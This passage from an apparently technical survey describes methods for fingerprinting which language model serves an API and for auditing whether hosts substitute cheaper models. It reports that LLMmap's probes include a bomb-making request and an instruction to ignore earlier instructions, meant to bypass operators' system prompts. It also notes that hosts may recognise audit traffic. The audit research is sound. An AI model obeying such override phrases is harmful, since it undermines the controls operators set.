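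The reported F1 scores combine how often the classifier is right when it identifies a model with how many of that model's cases it finds. The score was 85% on traffic from a different day, 74% across different networks and 71% through a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another machine. The decline is unsurprising because network delays blur the time gaps that the model produced.

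Timing also depends on the host's chips, its software and the number of other customers it is serving. Moving a model to faster chips will change the timing without changing the weights, and two different models on different hardware could run at similar speeds. A host can remove the signal by holding back each answer until it is complete, or by releasing tokens at a fixed pace.

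## Naming the model from a list of candidates

To name the model behind an endpoint, a tester needs a list of candidate models, a reference profile for each, and a rule for choosing among them based on the endpoint's answers. The list matters as much as the rule, because a method that works well on 20 unrelated models may fail on 20 versions of the same model.

### LLMmap

Pasquini and colleagues released LLMmap in 2024 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It was the first tool to apply Nmap's whole design to language models, with a fixed set of probes, a database of signatures and a matching step.

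Its 42 candidates are now mostly of historical interest. Six were proprietary: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The other 36 were open-weight models widely downloaded at the time, such as Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B.

Eight queries that each separate different models and get consistent answers from the same one can still make a poor set if they all reveal the same thing. Pasquini and colleagues therefore started with an empty set and added one query at a time from their pool. At each step they added the query that most improved accuracy on answers they had set aside for this purpose. They ended up with these eight:

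| Subject of the query | What the answer shows |
|---|---|
| Who created the model | Its claimed identity |
| How to build a bomb | The wording of its refusal |
| The size of its training dataset | A claim about itself, often invented |
| Whether climate change is a pressing issue, true or false | Its trained response to a contested subject |
| Its data cutoff date | A claim about itself, sometimes accurate |
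| Which language model it is | Its claimed identity |
| A greeting in French, English and Spanish | The language it replies in |
| Whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were real | Its trained response to a contested subject |

Three of the queries also include an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, which reduces the influence of the operator's system prompt. Adding it raised accuracy by 4% for the question about the model's creator but made little difference for harmful requests, which already get stable refusals.

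Nmap compares responses field by field, but sampled answers vary too much for that, so Pasquini and colleagues trained a neural network to match them. An existing embedding model first turns each query and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The network joins the lists for a query and its answer and compresses them into 384 numbers.

The eight compressed lists go through three layers of attention, an operation that updates each list with a weighted mix of the others, using weights learned in training. This allows the effect of one answer to depend on the others. A claim to be GPT-4, for example, might be evidence for GPT-4 when the refusal has OpenAI's usual wording and for Phi-3-mini when it doesn't. A final layer turns the result into a score for each of the 42 models. The trainable part has about 8 million parameters and takes up about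 30 megabytes, so it runs on an ordinary computer.

A tester rarely knows the operator's system prompt, so the network has to recognise models under prompts that were not in its training data. Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications with different system prompts and sampling settings. A fifth of these set-ups also used a template that either asked the model to reason step by step or added passages from documents to the question. They collected 60 system prompts, for roles such as financial adviser and library assistant, and used half for training and half for testing. No template was used in both training and testing. The network trained on each model's answers under 75 set-ups.

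The network named the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight queries. The first three queries alone gave about 90%, and accuracy levelled off after eight. Accuracy was at least 90% for every model except Llama 3 70B, which the network sometimes confused with a fine-tuned version of that model. Pasquini and colleagues also tested two other sets of eight queries, one chosen from 30 everyday requests and the other from 30 that GPT-4o had proposed. Both sets reached respectable accuracy, and the GPT-4o set did better, but neither matched the original eight.

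The version of LLMmap with an extendable database produces a signature, a list of 384 numbers, instead of a name. The network is trained on pairs of answer sets. It learns to give the two sets similar signatures if they came from the same model, even under different system prompts, and different signatures otherwise. To identify an endpoint, LLMmap computes its signature and finds the closest one in the database.

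This version was 91% accurate on models from its training data. To test it on new ones, Pasquini and colleagues left out one model, trained the network on the other 41, and added the missing model's signature to the database. They repeated this for all 42 models, and average accuracy was 81.2%. Accuracy was 81.7% on ten further models that had played no part in the design, including IBM's Granite 3.1 and Meta's Llama 3.2. These figures are a better guide to LLMmap's practical accuracy than 95.3%, because new models come out every few weeks and few users will retrain the network each time.

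### Counting one-word answers

A person can't check why LLMmap's network chose a particular model. Parikh instead identifies models by counting how often they give each answer to 96 questions, such as "Name a poet" and "Name a smell", from the census of one-word answers. A table of these counts is the model's profile. The candidates are the 94 models that gave at least eight usable answers to at least 90 of the questions. Parikh collected the answers through OpenRouter between July and October 2026, with no system prompt and a temperature of 1.

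Given a set of answers from an endpoint, each candidate model *m* gets the score

score(*m*) = Σ log[(*n* + 0.1) ÷ (*N* + 0.1 × *V*)],

with one term for each answer. Here *n* is the number of times model *m* gave that answer in its profile, *N* is the number of times it answered the question, and *V* is the number of different answers that all the models gave to the question, plus one. The fraction estimates the probability that model *m* would give the answer. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the model with the highest score wins. Statisticians call this a naive Bayes classifier.

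The added 0.1 is called a pseudocount. Without it, an answer missing from a model's profile would have a probability of zero, and that one answer would rule the model out regardless of the others. Eight samples are too few to justify ruling out a model this way.

In an invented example, an endpoint answers "heron" when asked for a bird, "jazz" for a genre and "granite" for a rock. Models A and B each have eight profile samples per question, and *V* is 5 for all three questions, so every denominator is 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.5.

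| Answer | Times A gave it | Times B gave it | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 7 | 0 | 7.1 ÷ 8.5 = 0.835 | 0.1 ÷ 8.5 = 0.012 |
| Jazz | 6 | 5 | 6.1 ÷ 8.5 = 0.718 | 5.1 ÷ 8.5 = 0.600 |
| Granite | 1 | 4 | 1.1 ÷ 8.5 = 0.129 | 4.1 ÷ 8.5 = 0.482 |

The natural logarithms add up to −2.56 for A and −5.68 for B. A's total is higher by about 3.1 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, which corresponds to odds of about 23 to 1 in favour of A. Most of this comes from the heron, which favours A by 71 to 1. Granite favours B by 3.7 to 1, and jazz makes little difference because both models often give that answer.

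The odds depend heavily on the pseudocount, because B never produced "heron". They would be about 212 to 1 with a pseudocount of 0.01 and less than 4 to 1 with a pseudocount of 1, though A would rank first each time. Parikh found the same accuracy with 0.01 as with 0.1, while a pseudocount of 1 lowered it by about five percentage points. The scores are therefore more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how certain the result is.

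To measure accuracy, Parikh held out two of each model's eight answers to a question, built the profiles from the other six, and repeated this until every answer had been held out once. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time.

| Questions | Exact model, one answer each | Exact model, two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
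| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Accuracy depends mostly on the total number of answers. Asking 40 questions once gave 92.5% accuracy and asking 20 questions twice gave 90.7%, so a new question helps slightly more than a repeat. With few answers, most mistakes were between models of different families. With all 96 questions, every remaining mistake was between models of the same family.

The scoring rule also makes a large difference. On the 66 questions that every model had answered eight times, Parikh compared three rules using 40 answers. The likelihood score identified 92% of models. Counting how often the endpoint's answers matched each model's most common answers identified 76%, because this ignores the occasional answers that distinguish models best. Choosing the model with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence identified 65%, because it requires estimating the endpoint's distribution, and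 one or two answers per question are too few for that.

Parikh also tried choosing the questions instead of drawing them at random, adding at each step the question that most raised the probability of the true model. Ten chosen questions, asked twice each, identified 81.1% of models, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. With 25 questions, the figures were 97.1% and 92.7%. Parikh chose the questions using one half of each model's answers and tested them on the other half, so that chance patterns in the first half could not inflate the results. When Parikh swapped the halves, only four of the first ten questions stayed the same: bird, dessert, landmark and reptile. Many questions seem to carry similar information, so a tester has many to choose from.

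These tests all used answers from the same collection as the profiles. In a stricter test, Parikh queried ten of the models through another host, DeepInfra, under random code names and recorded the guesses before looking up the true names. All ten guesses were right with the full set of questions, and eight were right with the best 20. With only ten models tested, the true accuracy of the full set could be as low as 69%. OpenRouter also uses DeepInfra as a host, so some of the reference answers may have come from DeepInfra.

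Parikh later used the method to check 96 commercial endpoints and found that a short system prompt lowers its accuracy by 6 to 16 points. The method's main advantage over a neural network is that anyone can check a result by reading the endpoint's answers next to the profiles. Adding a model also requires only eight answers to each question, with no training.

### Random numbers, multiple choice and continued answers

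*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses random choices instead of words. Its tool, IRIS, prompts an endpoint for coin flips, digits, or short strings of random digits. It describes each answer by 179 features, such as how often each symbol appears, how long the runs of one symbol are, and whether the model followed the requested format. A trained classifier turns these features into a probability for each candidate, and IRIS adds the logarithms of these probabilities across all the answers, much as Parikh does. According to Parikh, IRIS was 96.5% accurate on 17 endpoints with eight queries and 90% accurate on 45 models with 16 queries.

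Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, put many random choices into a single request. They asked 51 models for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355, chosen by instinct and without tools, and collected 5,036 answers to prompts in Chinese, Japanese and English. Their classifier combines 944 statistics with a small attention network. The statistics include how often each number and each final digit occurs and the size of the steps between neighbouring numbers, while the network processes each number in the context of the earlier ones. The statistics alone reached 91.3% accuracy, and adding the network raised it to 92.7%.

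Averaging the scores of two answers raised accuracy to 96.1%, and averaging four raised it to 97.1%. Of the 55 mistakes made with one answer, 18 named a model from a different developer, while none of the mistakes made with four answers did.

Evidence seems to build up within one long response to some extent, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it does so only over separate queries. With integer sequences, Meng and colleagues reached 50.3% accuracy using only the first 32 numbers of each answer and 92.7% using all 294. But accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, probably because numbers in the same answer depend on each other and repeat much of the same information.

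The 92.7% may also be too high for a real endpoint. Meng and colleagues did not control the system prompts, reasoning modes or other settings behind the answers, and they split the answers randomly into training and test sets. Both sets therefore contain answers collected in the same ways. If they reached one model mainly through a website and another through an API, the classifier could have learned some of that difference in addition to differences between the models themselves.

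Multiple-choice questions make answers even easier to count. CAPTA, a method by Yan and colleagues, identifies the model behind an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as looking up information on websites. A website the agent visits can't question the model directly, so it asks the agent multiple-choice questions as part of a verification step. CAPTA then compares the agent's choices with each model's stored choice frequencies, also by likelihood.

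The wording of the question matters as much as the options. When asked which of six African animals was the continent's most iconic symbol, four models chose the lion every time. When asked only to choose an African animal from the same list, GPT-5.6 Luna always chose the giraffe and Kimi K2.6 always chose the lion, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose the elephant and Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly chose the zebra. To automatically find questions that models answer differently, Yan and colleagues had several models propose options for each candidate question and kept the questions with the most varied proposals. Ten questions identified the model from among 25 with 99.0% accuracy.

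All these methods compare an endpoint with profiles that the tester made earlier, usually under a different system prompt. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, make the comparison afresh for each endpoint. Another language model first writes a question that suits the service, for example about Docker software for a Docker assistant. The endpoint answers it, and AdaptPrint then tests the candidates in three ways:

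- Each candidate answers the same question.
- Each candidate receives the beginning of the endpoint's answer and continues it, from three different points. AdaptPrint compares the continuations with what the endpoint actually wrote.
- The endpoint and the candidates all answer a follow-up question, with the first question and the endpoint's answer as context.

The second and third tests rely on the idea that a model given a long piece of its own text will produce similar wording again, even without the hidden system prompt. AdaptPrint measures similarity in meaning, using embeddings, and overlap in word sequences, then adds the scores.

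Li and colleagues tested 12 target models under 18 system prompts (216 cases), with 27 candidates. Accuracy was between 56.0% and 65.7% with one initial question and 80.6% with three. The right model was among the top five in 92.1% of cases. Combining tests helped considerably, since no single test exceeded 67.6% with three questions. The method sends six queries to the endpoint and 405 to the candidates in total, and costs about four cents per endpoint.

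In the same 216 cases, LLMmap was 36.6% accurate with reference signatures made under one general system prompt. It reached 57.4% when the references covered the other system prompts and the list contained only the 12 target models. AdaptPrint reached 87.0% on that shorter list. Part of the drop from LLMmap's original 95.3% probably comes from the system prompts, because Li and colleagues took many from real services, and these were several times as long as the ones from LLMmap's collection. LLMmap's 81.2% for newly added models is probably a fairer baseline, since Li and colleagues matched its output against stored signatures. Even so, accuracy depended heavily on the test conditions.

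| Method | Candidates | Queries to the endpoint | Accuracy | System prompts in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap (Pasquini and colleagues) | 42 | 8 | 95.3% | Many, all new to the classifier |
| One-word answers (Parikh) | 94 | 40 | 92.5% | None |
| IRIS (Zhang and colleagues) | 45 | 16 | 90% | Not part of the test |
| Integer sequences (Meng and colleagues) | 51 | 1 | 92.7% | Not controlled |
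| CAPTA (Yan and colleagues) | 25 | 10 questions | 99.0% | Not part of the main test |
| AdaptPrint (Li and colleagues) | 27 | 6 | 80.6% | 18, many from real services |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because each was tested on a different list of models. Choosing among 94 models is harder than choosing among 25, and closely related models are harder to separate than unrelated ones. Query counts aren't comparable either, because one method gets a single word from each query and another gets 294 numbers. AdaptPrint has the lowest accuracy in the table and LLMmap has one of the highest, but AdaptPrint did better when both were tested on the same models.

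*Every Model Leaves a Trace (2026)* makes a related criticism of reporting a single accuracy score for a fixed list. Such a score shows that answers contain identifying information, but gives little indication of how accuracy changes as the candidates become more alike. The remaining mistakes in Parikh's tests and the integer-sequence tests were between closely related models, so adding a few more versions of the same models could noticeably lower the scores.

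Operators can alter answers to make identification less accurate, but this makes their service less useful. Ordinary safeguards can also reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues tested a filter that rejects off-topic questions with the 18 system prompts, it blocked 133 of LLMmap's 144 queries but only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 initial questions. An operator who knows a tester's questions in advance could prepare for them, though the tester could keep some secret. Parikh's random sets of 40 questions all gave between 89% and 94% accuracy, so new questions might work about as well as published ones.

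### When the true model is not on the list

A closed-set classifier can only choose from its list of candidates, so it gives an unlisted model the name of the candidate that answers most like it, often a related model. This happened with Grok in the style experiment by Sun and colleagues. It is a serious problem for all the accuracy figures above, because a tester can't be sure that the list is complete.

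Even a large lead over the other candidates doesn't show that the endpoint is running the leading model. Suppose an endpoint gives three answers. Model A gave the first of them once in eight samples and never gave the other two, and model B gave none of them. By Parikh's formula, the odds are 11 to 1 for A over B. But A's profile implies that it would give those three answers only about once in 56,000 attempts, so the endpoint is probably running neither model. The odds show only that A fits slightly less badly than B. Parikh's classifier has no tested way of rejecting all 94 candidates.

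The usual way to handle a model that may not be on the list is to make two decisions. *Who Is Behind the Harness? (2026)* describes a classifier that picks the best match and a separate detector that then decides whether to accept it. The detector uses the strength of the best match and its lead over the other candidates. It is trained on examples of models both on and off the list. Nmap's novelty check for IPv6 serves a similar purpose.

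Pasquini and colleagues found that rejecting any match below a fixed level of similarity was unreliable, because the normal distance between an endpoint and its own stored signature varied from model to model. A model with very varied answers can sometimes be far from its own signature, while a model outside the database can be close to the signature of a similar model. They instead computed the endpoint's distance to every signature and summarised these distances with six statistics, including the mean, the minimum and the variance. A second classifier used these statistics to decide whether the model was in the database. It was right 82.3% of the time on ten new models. Half of the test cases were in the database, so guessing would have given 50%.

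AdaptPrint measures the gap between the similarity scores of the two closest candidates and names no model if the gap is too small. Li and colleagues tested this rule with the true model on the list and without it. A stricter threshold rejected more unknown models and made the accepted names more reliable, but it also rejected more correct answers. Related models can make the gap misleading. If the list contains two nearly identical models, the gap will be small even when one of them is the right answer. If a model missing from the list has exactly one close relative on it, the gap may be large and AdaptPrint may accept the wrong name.

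IRIS leaves a substituted model unnamed when the classifier's highest average probability is lower than in 95% of test runs with known models. By design, this also leaves about one known model in 20 unnamed. Yan and colleagues likewise aimed to reject no more than 5% of known models with their method, CAPTA. They profiled 20 models and kept five others as unknowns. CAPTA detected 89.9% of the unknown cases and correctly named 94.7% of the known ones. This is the best open-set result among these methods, but it depends on only five unknown models, and an unknown model that closely resembles a known one could be much harder to detect.

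Whether such error rates are acceptable depends on how often testers meet unknown models. Suppose a tester examines 1,000 endpoints, of which 100 run a model that isn't on the list. With CAPTA's rates, the tester would correctly reject about 90 of the 100 and wrongly reject about 45 of the other 900, so about a third of the rejections would be wrong. If LLMmap's detector made both kinds of error equally often, the tester would correctly reject about 82 and wrongly reject about 159, so about two thirds would be wrong. The tester would still match some of the 100 unlisted models to a listed one, about 10 with CAPTA and 18 with LLMmap.

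## Testing whether an API serves the model it claims

Verification requires only a trustworthy copy of the advertised model, not a list of candidates. Even if the endpoint serves that model, its answers will differ somewhat from the copy's by chance, so the tester runs a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint serves the advertised model, and the tester rejects it if such an endpoint would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed.

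A test can fail by flagging an endpoint that serves the claimed model, which is a false alarm, or by passing one that doesn't. Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate beforehand, often at 5%, and judge the test by its power, the probability that it flags an endpoint that doesn't serve the claimed model. Power depends on what the endpoint serves instead. The same test can have 100% power against another company's model and almost none against a lightly compressed copy of the claimed one.

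### Same distribution or same model

"The endpoint is honest" can mean two different things. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the reference copy gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the endpoint does. The strict null hypothesis is that the two output distributions are the same:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt and answer.

The looser one is that the endpoint runs the claimed model in some legitimate way:

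*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) for some configuration *c* in a set *C*.

*C* might include several temperatures, a default system prompt and more than one numerical precision. Because the null hypothesis covers many distributions, statisticians call it composite.

A host that runs the right weights at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1 violates the strict hypothesis but not the looser one, so failing a test of the strict hypothesis doesn't show that the host substituted another model. Passing the test doesn't show that the weights are the right ones either, because a fine-tuned copy might answer the tester's prompts exactly as the original does and differ only on subjects the tester never raised.

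With more data, a strict test is more likely to flag differences that don't matter. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, compared a model's answers to "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" with its answers to the same question with "R.A." in place of "RA". Given enough samples, a standard test detected a difference between the two distributions of answers.

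Published error rates also depend on the hypothesis being tested. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, an audit method from 2026, counts a false positive only when it rejects an endpoint that serves the claimed model under the reference configuration, so its false positive rate leaves out rejections of honest hosts that use other settings. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats such changes as a separate problem, in which an endpoint's configuration drifts while its name stays the same and the provider still considers it the same model.

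### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) built a practical test of the strict hypothesis in *Model Equality Testing*. In their simulations, the tester uses 25 prompts that each ask the model to continue a 100-character Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. The tester collects an average of ten answers per prompt from the reference copy and ten from the endpoint, all sampled at temperature 1 and up to 50 tokens long.

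Looking for identical answers would be useless, because answers of this length almost never repeat. Gao and colleagues instead use a string kernel, a function that measures how alike two pieces of text are. Their Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *y′*) = number of positions *i* where *y*ᵢ = *y′*ᵢ.

They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within each set of answers to similarity between the sets:

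MMD = average *k* within the reference answers + average *k* within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average *k* between the two.

Suppose the reference copy answers "cat" and "car", the endpoint answers "dog" and "dot", and the kernel counts the positions where two answers have the same letter. "Cat" and "car" match in two positions, and so do "dog" and "dot". Of the four pairs between the sources, only "cat" and "dot" match, in their last letter, so the average between the sources is 0.25. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5.

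To find out whether an MMD of 3.5 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets and calculate the MMD again. If both sources have the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are arbitrary and shuffling should make little difference. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the real one. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two splits give −2.5 and −1. The real split has the highest MMD, but the p-value is still one third because four answers are far too few. With 250 answers on each side, the tester can shuffle thousands of times and reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same if the p-value is below 0.05. Gao and colleagues mostly drew fresh reference samples instead of shuffling, and found the same trends with both methods.

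The test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked copies of five open-weight models. It was much weaker against copies with 16-bit instead of 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

APIs usually return text instead of tokens, so a tester may have to compare characters, which is harder. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, the test had the following power at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

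| What the endpoint served | Power |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, OLMo 7B or Llama 3 70B | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a watermark | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits | 7% |

The test flagged the 8-bit copy barely more often than it would flag an endpoint serving the claimed model. The Hamming kernel also compares each position separately, so the test would not distinguish two models that use the same tokens equally often at each position, even if they combined those tokens into different sequences.

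In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints where nine providers offered four Llama models. Because a provider could legitimately run a model at full precision or at 16 bits, they used Meta's published weights at both precisions as references and rejected an endpoint only if it differed from both. They repeated each test ten times and flagged an endpoint if at least half the tests rejected it. Testing the most expensive endpoint cost less than $1 for each set of prompts.

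The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale all passed. Together had announced that it quantized its models, so the test does not always detect a change that a provider has announced. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.

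The 11 endpoints produced different answers from the reference weights, but this doesn't prove that the sellers had swapped the model. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers were less varied than they should have been, which could happen even with the correct weights if the host ignored the requested temperature. Later audits have extended such checks to resellers and newer models.

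### The rank-based uniformity test

An API provider can easily notice a test that sends the same odd request ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that asks each question only once. The questions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT.

The extra computation runs on the tester's own copy of the model, which generates 100 answers to each question. The tester then runs every answer through this copy to find each token's rank among all possible next tokens. An answer's score is the logarithm of its average token rank, so unexpected tokens raise the score.

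Next, the tester ranks the endpoint's answer against the 100 reference answers. If it scores higher than 37 of them, with no ties, its rank is 0.37. If the endpoint has the same distribution as the reference, its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its ranks over 100 questions should be spread evenly. If many of them are close to 1, the endpoint often produces words to which the claimed model assigns low probability.

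The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the ranks are. It sorts the *n* ranks from smallest to largest, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and calculates

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]².

The fraction (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where the *i*th rank would be if the ranks were evenly spaced. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if a value of ω² this large would occur less than 5% of the time with an endpoint that serves the model it claims.

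This test needs only text from the endpoint, but the tester must have a local copy of the claimed model that gives its scores for every token, so the test works only for open-weight models. Instead of a local copy, Model Equality Testing needs answers from a trusted source, such as the developer's own API.

Zhu and colleagues also considered a host that sends only some requests to a substitute model. They measured power as this share rose from 0% to 100% and averaged the results, so no test can quite reach an average of 1.

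| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |

Neither test can reliably detect an 8-bit copy. The rank-based test's advantage on 4-bit copies is large for Gemma and slight for Llama.

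The rank-based test is also less sensitive to formatting than MMD. On a Mistral endpoint run by Hugging Face, MMD rejected the null hypothesis in every trial, and the rank-based test rejected it in 19%. The endpoint omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%.

### Allowing for honest differences

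Both tests lose most of their value when the tester allows for differences between honest hosts. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) listed 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of a model, with different temperatures, precisions, default prompts and penalties for repeating words. They adapted both tests and raised the thresholds until neither test gave too many false alarms under any configuration. With 200 API requests, neither test then ever detected a host that sent 10% of its requests to another model. A change in temperature affects every answer, so a test with a threshold high enough to allow for that change also misses a substitute model that writes one answer in ten.

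Their own method, API-TAIL, uses this difference between settings and substitutes. The tester runs each returned answer through a local copy of the claimed model and calculates

*z* = Σ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) ÷ √(Σ σₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, *H*ₜ is the average surprisal the model would expect at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. If the model expects a total surprisal of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a total of 60 gets a *z* of 4.

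API-TAIL then finds the single temperature that brings the sum of all the *z* scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of a setting that shifts every answer's score together. A substitute model's answers tend to stay unusual at any temperature, so API-TAIL counts the answers whose *z* is still above 3. It flags the endpoint if the count is higher than honest configurations normally produce. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

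Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints they had classified as honest and ordinary, and no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then mixed in real answers from other models to make up 10% of each batch of 200.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, up to 30 tokens | Power, up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
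| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

An API that serves the previous release of the claimed model is difficult to catch, and this could plausibly happen if the host never upgraded. API-TAIL never detected this substitution in long answers from the developer's platform, even with 400 requests.

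The results also depend on which setups the tester accepts as honest. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition penalties from their list of honest setups, API-TAIL flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits. They also accepted 4-bit copies as honest, so API-TAIL is the wrong test for a buyer who paid for 16 bits. The list did not include every hidden system prompt, and in 79% of short-answer audits API-TAIL flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own prompt.

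### Bruckner's one-word protocol

Bruckner's protocol, published in July 2026, accepts a claim if the endpoint's answers are close enough to the reference, without testing whether they are identical. It uses the one-word questions described earlier. The ten tasks include random numbers, cities, letters, words, colours and animals, favourite numbers and colours, and a coin flip. Bruckner asks each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which gives 40 combinations of task and language, called "cells".

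The tester first builds a reference profile from a deployment they trust, then asks the endpoint the same questions. For each cell, they calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of answers. The endpoint passes if the average divergence is below a threshold. The test needs no weights or token probabilities, so it also works for private models, provided their developer sells access directly.

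Bruckner set the threshold the way engineers test fingerprint scanners and face recognition. A genuine trial compares two halves of one model's answers, and an impostor trial compares half of one model's answers with half of another's. The 165 models gave 165 genuine trials and 165 × 164 = 27,060 impostor trials. Raising the threshold rejects fewer genuine pairs but accepts more impostor pairs. The equal error rate, at which the same percentage of each is misclassified, was 7.3% with all 40 cells. At that threshold, about 12 of the 165 genuine pairs fail and nearly 2,000 impostor pairs pass.

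Fewer cells make the check cheaper but less accurate. Each cell in these trials needs about 15 answers of one word.

| Cells | Queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

The last 480 queries lower the error rate by only about three percentage points, so a tester with many endpoints to check might reasonably stop at eight cells and examine the suspicious endpoints further.

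A buyer should expect more errors than these figures suggest. Both halves of a genuine pair came from the same collection, with the same mix of hosts, whereas a buyer's reference usually comes from a different host than the endpoint. A genuine pair was closer than an impostor pair 97.1% of the time when the reference came from the same collection, but only 88.0% of the time when it came from another provider. Most impostor pairs also came from different developers, which made them easier to tell apart, while a dishonest seller might choose a cheaper model from the same family. With only 165 genuine trials, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

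### When substitutes are rare

As with models missing from a list of candidates, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common substitutes are. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 endpoints, of which 20 serve a substitute, and both error rates are 7.3%. On average, the test flags 18.5 of the 20 substitutes and 71.5 of the 980 honest endpoints. The share of correct flags is

(20 × 0.927) ÷ (20 × 0.927 + 980 × 0.073) = 18.5 ÷ 90 = 21%.

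In this example, 20 of the 1,000 endpoints are substitutes. The tester flags about 90 endpoints, but only about 19 of those are substitutes. A pass is much more reliable than a flag, because the 910 endpoints that pass include only one or two substitutes. If 200 of the endpoints were substitutes, about 76% of the flags would be correct.

Retesting the 90 flagged endpoints would help if the second test's errors were independent of the first's. The second test would then flag about 17 endpoints that serve a substitute model and 5 that serve the claimed one, so 77% of its flags would be correct. But many false alarms have lasting causes, such as an unusual temperature or a hidden system prompt, so repeating the same test would probably produce the same errors. Using a different kind of test, or asking the host about its settings, would be more useful.

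The tester could also use a stricter threshold. If 2% of endpoints are substitutes, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.9% for half the flags to be correct, assuming the test still caught as many substitutes. In practice, a stricter threshold would also miss more substitutes.

### The case against software-only checks

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that checks based on software alone are "fundamentally unreliable". They write that text-based tests need many queries and still miss subtle substitutions.

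Substitution is harder to detect when a host sends only some of its requests to another model. If it sends a share *q* of them, the average features of its answers move only *q* of the way towards the substitute's. Because MMD is a squared distance, it falls to *q*² of its value under full substitution. Substituting 10% of answers therefore produces only 1% of the full MMD, which the tester has to detect among the same random variation.

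Token probabilities carry more information than text, but Cai and colleagues found that comparing them also fails because of ordinary noise, such as rounding differences between chips. This noise sometimes changes the text. When Bruckner repeated each question at a temperature of zero, answers from one provider agreed in 90.4% of cells, compared with 84.5% when answers were pooled across providers.

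A host may also treat tests differently from other traffic. If it can recognise a test, it can answer with the advertised model and serve its customers a cheaper one. The result is then accurate for the test requests but not for what customers receive, and increasing the test's statistical power doesn't correct this.

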